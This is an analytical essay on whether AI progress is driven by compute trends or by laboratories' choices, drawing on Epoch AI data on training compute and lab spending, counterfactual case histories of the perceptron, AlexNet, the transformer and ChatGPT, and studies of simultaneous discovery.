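If spending is a choice, some developers should sometimes choose to spend less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each full generation of GPT, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

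The explanation depends on how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and in post-training, developers then teach it to answer questions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made more post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that used to require $200 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

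Epoch AI argues that applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken OpenAI too long, because post-training a large model requires many experiments and a good supply of suitable problems. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. Training a smaller model was a way to release a better product by August 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

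All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company may well have used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The case is poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering, but it shows that a laboratory can shift compute between uses and depart from the usual trend line while its total spending grows.

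GPT-5 was an extreme case of a more common pattern. Epoch AI points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the largest runs grew about 5-fold a year. Some of the most expensive models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat cheaper rivals. The familiar compute trend describes the largest runs, which were often not done by the developers of the best models.

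Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old pattern, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. GPT-6 Astra probably did use more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Those were Blackwell chips, which are faster than H100s. Even 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a month if they were never idle, slightly more than the 2.1 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for the whole of GPT-4.5.

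It is much harder to say whether 2026 models are back on the trend. Growth of 5-fold a year from Grok 4 would imply about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and the number of chips alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra came close. In July, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that Anthropic's Mythos and the base model of GPT-5.5 were the first models large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The guess is based on the likely size of the models and the memory of the chips that run them, so it is weak evidence.

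### Whether compute produces algorithms

Laboratories also use chips to look for better methods, so with fewer chips they would have made less algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and less for final training runs or serving customers.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute researchers have needed to develop new methods. It covers 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the training runs in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The table gives some examples, with speed in trillions of operations per second (an H100 chip performs about 1,000).

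| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Cuts text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training memory over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Organises attention better on the chip | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The experiments in the transformer paper would take a single H100 about half a day at full speed. ZeRO needed almost no FLOP because it leaves the mathematical result unchanged and can be checked without training a whole model. Testing it still required a large cluster. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP in this sense.

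Among the rest, operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Both rates exceed the 1.3-fold annual fall in the price of compute that Barnett uses for comparison, so researchers were spending more on compute as well as buying it more cheaply. But later ideas didn't necessarily need more compute, since researchers with larger clusters may simply have run larger experiments.

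Barnett then counted how many innovations could have been developed under a legal limit on compute. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, excludes about half of them, and so does a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count probably overstates how many innovations a cap would prevent in one respect, since researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and abandon failures sooner. It understates the number in other respects, because published papers leave out most failed attempts and later teams often had to confirm at much larger scale that an idea worked.

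The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer, which falls well under both caps, contributed far more than most of the others. But under a permanent cap, nobody could have trained the large models in which the transformer helps most. And because the list covers only pre-training in open models, it provides little evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic gained from their experiments.

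Better algorithms also contributed to the growth in compute. Developers could not have used tens of thousands of chips for one model without methods such as ZeRO, and few boards would have paid for the chips if earlier methods had stopped improving with scale.

### Compute as a choice

The effect of compute in a regression combines the effects of cheaper chips and larger budgets. Compute accounts for about 1.9 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, based on the coefficients of Mertens and colleagues and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. GPT-4.5 used about 260 times as much compute, but chips became only about 1.9 times as cost-effective in the 19 months between the two models. Cheaper chips therefore account for about 0.2 of the 1.9. The other 1.7 comes from OpenAI paying for a run more than a hundred times as expensive as Meta's.

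In the contrast case, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to its GPT-4.5, compute rose tenfold in about two years, and cheaper chips account for a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. In both comparisons, most of the extra compute came from decisions to spend more, so the claim that compute explains most of the progress is compatible with the claim that decisions do.

Laboratories seem to make different decisions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in H100 equivalents, how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

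| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

xAI probably had the least capacity of the five, yet it had made the largest known training run that July. Its rivals could have made a larger one and used their chips for something else. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that his company spends "somewhat less than some of the other players", and presents this as a deliberate policy of caution.

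A defender of the trend view can reply that competition leaves very little room for such policies, so laboratories have little real choice about their budgets. If more compute makes better models and customers prefer better models, a laboratory that refuses to spend will lose customers, then investors, and eventually the ability to train frontier models. *GATE* assumes a version of this argument by treating investment in compute as the best response to expected returns.

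Anthropic's later spending fits the reply fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling. Epoch AI says that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly. Amodei's caution may have affected when Anthropic bought compute more than how much it eventually bought.

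The history of the largest training run supports the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's list, the record passed from Google's PaLM and its variants in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, back to Google with Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December, and to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok 3 used seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which is what growth of 5-fold a year predicts for the 14 months between them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, with about 60% of its compute, so the trend would have changed little without xAI in February 2025. GPT-4 is better evidence for the importance of one laboratory. It came eleven months after PaLM and used about eight times as much compute, whereas the trend predicts between four and five times as much. However, the estimates are rough, and Epoch AI labels those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "low-precision".

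Competition also doesn't always push spending upwards. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced investors' demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Companies feel pressure to match a rival's spending only once they believe that larger models will be profitable. *GATE* has an optional extension in which investors are unsure what additional compute will achieve and learn from results. Under those conditions, a laboratory that makes an early, risky investment can raise everyone's spending by showing that it works. The argument that competition drives spending is therefore much stronger for 2026 than for 2020, when nobody had yet earned much money from a large language model.

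Knowing whether companies raised their budgets before or after a rival showed that a larger run was worthwhile would help separate the two readings. If competition sets budgets, companies with similar access to money and chips should end up spending similar amounts, and when one cuts back for internal reasons, such as a dispute among its owners, the others should soon buy the chips it gave up. If leaders' judgement matters more, large differences should persist between companies in similar positions, and total spending should stay lower for some time after a cut. Board papers would also help, especially if they showed how close a company came to approving a much smaller run. Data on finished models include what each company spent but not the alternatives it turned down.

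## Case histories of decisions that might have gone otherwise

Letters, interviews and funding records sometimes show which alternatives an organisation turned down. To judge how much its choice mattered, a historian must work out what would have followed from one of those alternatives. Many historians distrust that step, and *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation in Historiography* (Seppälä, 2012) reviews their objections. E. H. Carr spoke of "parlour-games with might-have-beens", and Benedetto Croce wanted to keep the word "if" out of history altogether. Defenders reply that even the critics rely on such reasoning without admitting it. Anyone who says that Themistocles' plan won the battle of Salamis implies that the Greeks would probably have lost without it.

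### How historians discipline a "what if"

The sociologist Max Weber described the procedure in an essay of 1906. The historian imagines one fact removed or changed, then uses general knowledge of how people and institutions behave to judge what could have been expected. Weber called this a judgement of "objective possibility" because it rests on knowledge that others can check. He argued that the battle of Marathon mattered a great deal because the Persians, had they won, would probably have encouraged a priestly culture in Greece, as they did elsewhere in their empire. He thought the two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 mattered little, because the city was so tense that almost any incident would have done the same.

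Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (1996, reissued in 2020), turned this kind of reasoning into six criteria:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and which outcome is in question, and change one cause at a time.
- Logical consistency: use connecting principles that are compatible with one another and with the change.
- Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles.
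- Theoretical consistency: use principles that agree with established theory.
- Statistical consistency: use principles that agree with established statistical findings.
- Projectability: check what the same principles imply about other, real cases.

The first criterion is harder to satisfy than it looks. Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), asks what he would have had for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have had bread if his children had eaten the oatmeal, but if he had not been shopping, there would have been no bread either. He recommends imagining the kitchen without oatmeal but otherwise unchanged, and not asking how the oatmeal would most likely have gone missing. Laboratory decisions are ambiguous in the same way. If investors had lost interest in language models and OpenAI had therefore not trained GPT-4,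 its rivals would probably have held back too, but if a quarrel inside OpenAI had stopped the training, they would have been free to go ahead.

The best-known quantified case comes from economic history. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move American farm products by water and wagon instead of by rail. He included indirect costs, such as the larger stocks that merchants would have needed while canals were frozen. The total, which he called the social saving of the railroads, was less than 3% of national output, or under a year's growth at the time. Americans without railroads would probably have extended their waterways, so Fogel also considered about 5,000 miles of additional canals, which would have reduced the loss further.

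Fogel also suggested that without railroads Americans might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that implies cars fifty years early should imply railroads as well. Virmajoki thinks this objection fails, because one can remove the railroads by a "surgical intervention" without changing any theory about the world. He is right about the removal, but a claim about what would have replaced the railroads still needs its own evidence. There is such evidence for canals, which engineers in 1890 had been building for generations, but none for early cars.

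A historian studying an AI case therefore has to identify the choice, find an alternative that the people involved could have taken, establish what others were doing at the time, and estimate how much the outcome would have changed and how certain that estimate is.

### The perceptron and the book that attacked it

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple versions of the machine could not perform certain tasks efficiently. For more than a decade afterward, there was very little American research on neural networks. Most of the field instead pursued symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Minsky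 encouraged the view that the book was responsible, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

The obvious alternative is that Minsky and Papert never wrote it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave him fit badly with Minsky's claim. All three of the main American groups had run into the same obstacle years earlier. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections would eventually learn any task it could represent, but there are simple tasks it cannot represent. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output comes on when

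w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths, and t is a threshold. With both inputs off, the output must stay off, so t cannot be negative. Each input alone must turn it on, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. But then their sum also exceeds t, and the output comes on when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

Researchers knew that a second layer solves the problem, but they had no reliable rule for training it. J. K. Hawkins explained the difficulty in a 1961 review, and Rosenblatt listed it as an open problem in 1962. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive antennas, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic AI at about the same time, and its funding for neural networks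 ran out in 1966. Two of the three groups had therefore given up about three years before the book came out.

Rosenblatt continued his research, but he was short of money. The Office of Naval Research, his main backer, made grants of $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give a project millions, but it preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Congress then required military research to show a direct military use, and according to a colleague, Rosenblatt's remaining grants "melted like summer snow". He died in a boating accident in 1971.

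Better funding might not have produced useful machines. Marshall Yovits, who had approved Rosenblatt's early grants, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that early computers saved on expensive silicon by reusing one small processor, whereas a machine built as a network needs a great deal of silicon at once. LeCun's digit recogniser took three days to train in 1989. If a computer of the same price was a thousand times slower twenty years earlier, as Moore's law implies, the training would have taken about eight years.

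Hardware can't explain everything, though. Paul Werbos described a version of backpropagation, the method that solved the training problem, in his 1974 thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986. A larger research community might have noticed it sooner, though its first applications would have been small. In Europe, research on neural networks remained relatively strong in the 1970s, mostly in connection with psychology and biology, although Europeans could read the same book and buy similar computers. This comparison is only a partial test, but it suggests that American funding and the prestige of symbolic AI made the decline deeper than it had to be.

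Olazaran himself gives a social explanation in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's book as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI was by then an established field, with its own funding and authorities. This explains well why people accepted a broader conclusion than the book had proved. Minsky and Papert had proved theorems about one-layer machines, and offered only an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be "sterile". But Olazaran starts from the principle that technical superiority results from a controversy ending, and so can't explain why the controversy ended. That makes it hard for him to give full weight to Widrow's reason for leaving, which was that he could not train the second layer.

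The American decline would probably have begun at about the same time without the book. The book may well have prolonged it by discouraging newcomers in the 1970s, but nobody can say by how many years. The criticism would have existed anyway, since Minsky had published some of it in 1961 and much of the rest was familiar by the mid-1960s.

### AlexNet and the contest that made it famous

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the next-best team's was 26.2%. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a vision researcher who said that leading specialists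 responded to the announcement by looking for reasons why the method could not work. Yann LeCun, who was in the room, confirmed that the models were the same as those he had invented in the 1980s.

The Toronto team could easily have stayed out of the contest. Krizhevsky had been training networks on much smaller images, and a paper on that work would have been respectable. Estimating what his absence would have changed requires knowing how close other groups were to a similar result.

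Some other groups were very close to building a network like AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Dan Cireșan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues in Switzerland had already trained networks of the same general type on graphics chips, and in 2011 they won a contest to recognise traffic signs with about half as many errors as human testers. Earlier in 2012, researchers at Google had trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores and tested it on ImageNet pictures. Several companies were also using deep networks for speech recognition. Nearly all the leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest were deep networks, but those teams had seen AlexNet win.

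If Krizhevsky had not entered the ImageNet contest, another team would probably have won it with a deep network one or two contests later. This estimate is rough because Cireșan's group had never tackled ImageNet, and moving from small images to large ones took considerable engineering. A delay of more than three years seems very unlikely, because many people had the necessary chips and knew the basic method.

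The dataset may have been harder to replace than the network. Fei-Fei Li's team, which published ImageNet in 2009, had hired online workers to label millions of images while most vision researchers were working on better algorithms. The leading contest before it covered 20 categories and far fewer pictures, so a large network had much less to learn from. No other team was about to release a labelled collection of similar size and quality. Cireșan's victories on smaller tests had not changed the field's methods, and without ImageNet, a Toronto victory on one of those tests might have had just as little effect. By this reasoning, Li's decision to build the dataset mattered more than Krizhevsky's decision to enter the contest, at least to when vision researchers changed their methods.

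### The transformer and its possible substitutes

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM make poor use of graphics chips because they read a text one word at a time. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation program, so that it could look back at the relevant words of the sentence it was translating. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The resulting network, the transformer, could process all the words of a training text in parallel.

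If the eight had been working on other projects that year, the field would still have had alternatives to the transformer. Google researchers, including one of the eight, had shown in 2016 that a small network could compare sentences using attention without recurrence. DeepMind had a translation program that used convolution, a method that combines neighbouring words, instead of recurrence. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers presented a program that combined convolution with attention and, like the transformer, could train in parallel. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the largest transformer scored 28.4, a clear improvement on the 25.2 scored by Facebook's program but not an overwhelming one.

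Virmajoki's *Cementing Science* (2019) recommends deciding which feature of a science one wants to explain before asking whether it could have been different. For the transformer, the answer depends on the feature. Several groups were trying to parallelize the training of language networks because their chips were suited to parallel computation, so some parallel design was very likely. The transformer's exact arrangement was much less likely. Without it, the field might have spent a few years improving convolutional networks, which might have gained less from larger budgets.

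Later designs show that the transformer has good substitutes. Mamba, published in December 2023, carries a running memory like an LSTM but trains in parallel, and it matched transformers of similar size in tests with up to about three billion parameters. However, its inventors had six years of experience with transformers. Assuming that they would have found Mamba in 2018 would repeat Fogel's mistake with the early motor car, because whatever produced Mamba that quickly should also have produced the transformer. Substitutes that researchers were already building in 2017 are more like Fogel's canals, and comparing the transformer only with a plain LSTM ignores them, just as comparing railroads only with existing wagon roads would ignore canals.

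Without the 2017 transformer paper, somebody else would most plausibly have published a network based mainly on attention within about two years. This conclusion is less certain than the one about AlexNet because no contest forced research groups to reveal their progress. The transformer's greatest advantage also appears only in training runs far larger than anyone was doing in 2017, so researchers might have tried a similar design and dropped it.

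Google's decision to publish the transformer design probably affected who benefited more than when the idea arrived. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI would have had to wait for somebody else to publish something as good.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. That month Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. Over the next fiscal year, Nvidia's annual revenue from data centres rose from $15 billion to $47.5 billion.

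OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it in early 2023. According to Kevin Roose's report in *The New York Times* in February 2023, managers surprised employees in mid-November by telling them to get a chatbot ready using an older model, partly because they feared that a rival would launch one first. The chatbot was online about two weeks later. For this decision to have gone otherwise, OpenAI only had to keep the plan it had a few weeks earlier, which is a smaller change to history than any of the other cases requires.

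Other companies had comparable systems. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but allowed the public only limited tests, and its managers later cited the damage that wrong answers could do to the company's reputation. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Two other companies did release chatbots to the public in 2022: Meta in August, and Character.AI, which was founded by former Google researchers, in September. Neither chatbot caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT's success depended on its quality and wide usefulness as well as on the decision to release a chatbot.

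If OpenAI had kept to its plan, it would probably have released GPT-4 to the public as a chatbot in March 2023, and the rush of investment would have started about four months later than it did. GPT-4 would have been just as capable, because its training had already finished. If all later spending on compute had also slipped by four months, then with training compute growing 5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest run at any later date would have been lower by a factor of 5^(4/12), or about 1.7. That factor is probably an upper limit, since shortages of chips and power would have slowed some of the spending anyway, and laboratories could have caught up later.

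The effect would have been larger if OpenAI had been as cautious as Google and released neither model. Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to outside users in March 2023 under pressure from ChatGPT, so without that pressure a delay of a year or more is possible. But OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, so holding both models back would have required a change of policy, not just of schedule. ChatGPT is therefore strong evidence that a single decision can change the timing of a boom by months, but much weaker evidence that it can determine whether the boom happens.

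### Hindsight, credit and missing records

Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Someone who believes in trends will find a substitute for every invention, while those who believe in laboratories will see every decision as a turning point. Virmajoki is less worried and suggests mapping the possible histories that each theory allows. This is a sensible way to show how much remains unsettled, but a forecaster still has to judge which of those histories is more probable, using evidence whose quality varies a good deal between the four cases.

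Hindsight has distorted the perceptron story twice. While symbolic AI dominated, people treated the failure of neural networks as obvious. After the revival of the 1980s, they said that Minsky and Papert had wrongly condemned a promising field. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert compares that later story to a fairy tale and says that *Perceptrons* had demonstrated much less than its readers believed. The account given here mostly avoids this problem because it relies on difficulties that Hawkins and Rosenblatt described in the early 1960s, before the outcome was known. Cireșan's results likewise appeared before AlexNet's. Hindsight is a bigger problem in the transformer case. The attention papers of 2016 look like steps towards the transformer only because we know which idea succeeded, and at the time they were a few among many. The ChatGPT case relies on hindsight when it assumes that GPT-4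 would have caused a similar sensation if it had come first.

Participants also have reasons to tell the story in a particular way. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky took credit for ending the research. By 1988, when they had returned, Papert blamed the culture of AI for misreading the book and pointed out that more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. The researchers Olazaran interviewed in 1989 may have preferred to say they left because of a technical problem rather than because they had lost an argument, but the dates of their departures support their account. The interviewee quoted by Cardon and colleagues remembered error rates of 17% and 27%, each a little too high, and described Krizhevsky as an outsider whom Hinton had locked in a room until his program worked. This account is poor evidence of how far ahead Krizhevsky was, but the published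 contest results don't depend on anyone's memory. Accounts of ChatGPT can't be checked in this way. Anthropic benefits if people see its delay as restraint, and Google benefits if they see it as cautious, when it may also have been slow.

Failed projects and rejected proposals tend to leave fewer records than successful ones. Olazaran had trouble learning about Rosenblatt's last projects and his funding, and had to rely partly on the officials who had funded him or declined to fund him further. The ImageNet organisers, unusually, published the scores of losing teams. Researchers rarely publish designs that failed, so nobody knows how many groups came close to the transformer in 2017. If there were several, the estimate of a two-year delay is too long. Most of the internal discussions among managers at Google and OpenAI in 2022 are also still private, including any arguments at Google for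 releasing LaMDA first and how serious they were.

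## Simultaneous discovery and the time rivals need to catch up

If several groups were close to the transformer in 2017, Google's researchers were easier to replace than their fame suggests. Sociologists call a discovery that two or more people make independently a multiple. Some have argued that multiples are so common that almost any discovery would have come without its discoverer. In AI, the time rivals take to match a new model provides related evidence. People often use both to estimate how much later an advance would have come without the person or company behind it, but neither measures this directly.

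### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that each had at least two independent claimants. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers describing a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn argued that an invention depends heavily on existing knowledge and devices. Once there were boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat.

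According to their own notes, Ogburn and Thomas compiled their list from published histories of science, although Kevin Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that they combed through scientists' letters and notebooks. Historians record rival claims mostly for famous discoveries, so the list can't show how common multiples were among discoveries in general. Some entries are also only loosely simultaneous. The list counts Gregor Mendel's work on heredity as a multiple, although he presented his results in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered them 35 years later, in 1900.

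Robert Merton, who discussed 264 multiples in a 1961 paper, went further. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples", so that a discovery with only one discoverer is an exception that needs explaining. One of his reasons was that scientists often stop working on a problem when someone else makes the discovery first. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for instance, wrote that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors take them up. But abandoned work rarely leaves a record, so a historian who finds only one discoverer can always suppose that there were others.

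Outstanding scientists still matter under Merton's hypothesis. According to *What Technology Wants*, Lord Kelvin made 30 discoveries that other people also made independently. It probably took many people to match all 30. A laboratory could likewise be hard to replace even if some rival would have made each of its advances.

### How chance produces multiples

Multiples can be common even if no particular discovery is inevitable. Suppose there are many possible discoveries, and each researcher has a small chance of making any one of them, regardless of what the others do. The number of people who make a given discovery then follows a Poisson distribution,

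P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!,

where k is the number of discoverers and μ is the average number per possible discovery. Some discoveries get two or three discoverers by luck, just as some paving stones catch two or three of the first raindrops while others stay dry.

The psychologist Dean Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports a 1978 study in which this distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. The table below makes a similar comparison for the 148 entries in the 1922 list. It counts partners whose names the list joins with a hyphen as one claimant, and sets μ at 1.17 to match the numbers of double and triple discoveries.

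| Claimants | Entries in the list | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| None | not recorded | 132 |
| 1 | not recorded | 154 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 6 | fewer than 1 |

The model implies that another 154 discoveries had exactly one discoverer, and that everyone missed a further 132, or 31% of the total, although these were as easy to make as the rest. Simonton similarly argued that discoveries are too improbable to avoid many failures, so progress is largely indeterminate. In his 1979 analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained multiples best, ahead of the spirit of the age.

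The fit is less impressive than it looks, because μ was chosen using the numbers of double and triple discoveries. The model predicts only about 3 entries with five or more claimants, but the list has 13. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same kind of long tail in four collections, including Merton's and a later one by Simonton with 1,434 cases. A likely reason is that researchers crowd around some problems and neglect others. The chance that everyone misses a discovery is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, if it would have ten discoverers on average, but 61% if it would have only half a discoverer.

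Li and colleagues nevertheless think their results support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. They count two papers as the same breakthrough if both displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new work instead of the old. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model, so the two pieces of work were not independent. And a collection of only multiples, however large, can't show how many discoveries had no second discoverer.

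### How often somebody else has the same idea

A better test takes all the ideas in a field and counts those that more than one group had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database, usually before publication, so economists could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. They found this overlap for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else reached the result first in about 2.5% of projects. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patent applications.

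Clancy uses these rates for a rough calculation. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Cases of long isolation also suggest that ideas can go unfound for decades. After the Cold War, Soviet colleagues helped a Harvard mathematician with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, although he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer.

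However, these rates are averages over ordinary work, and people compete hardest for results they already know to be valuable. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that are clearly going to be big. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found many simultaneous discoveries among Nobel Prize-winning papers, including those on the Higgs mechanism in particle physics.

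*What Technology Wants* describes six wartime teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that each worked out the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction, although secrecy kept them apart. Four teams treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to build a bomb. Any good team could evidently have found the formula, but its consequences depended on what each team decided to do with it.

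The date therefore determines whether a large language model is more like the chain-reaction formula or an ordinary paper. Few people were sure in 2019 that such models were valuable, but every leading laboratory knew it by 2026.

### The claim that the future is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the argument from multiples to AI. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each technology depends on earlier ones and the economic incentives are unavoidable. They write that any barriers people put up "will only delay the inevitable".

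Their evidence includes famous simultaneous inventions, such as the telephone, the jet engine and the modern process for making aluminium. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and cities on a rectangular plan. Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available around 2020.

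Two years is very little in the history of agriculture, but it is a long time in AI. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years. The inference from Nvidia's revenue concerns the supply of chips, not whether any one company had collected enough of them or wanted to. A second company did not release a model at GPT-4's level until February 2024, about four years after the chips existed. Because GPT-4 was built, it can't show how often a technology remains unbuilt after it becomes possible.

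In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives examples of technologies that people could have used and didn't. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, since a determinist can say of any neglected technology that its advantages were not decisive. The objection is fair unless the determinist specifies in advance how large the advantage must be and how long people may take to act on it.

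Drago's main counterexample is AI itself. Google published the transformer although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that such choices have brought general AI decades closer. The case histories suggest a much smaller effect: the release of ChatGPT sped things up by about four months, and the invention of the transformer by perhaps two years. Drago points out that experts now expect general AI far sooner than they did in 2020, but this doesn't show that anyone changed when it will arrive, because the 2020 forecasts may have been wrong.

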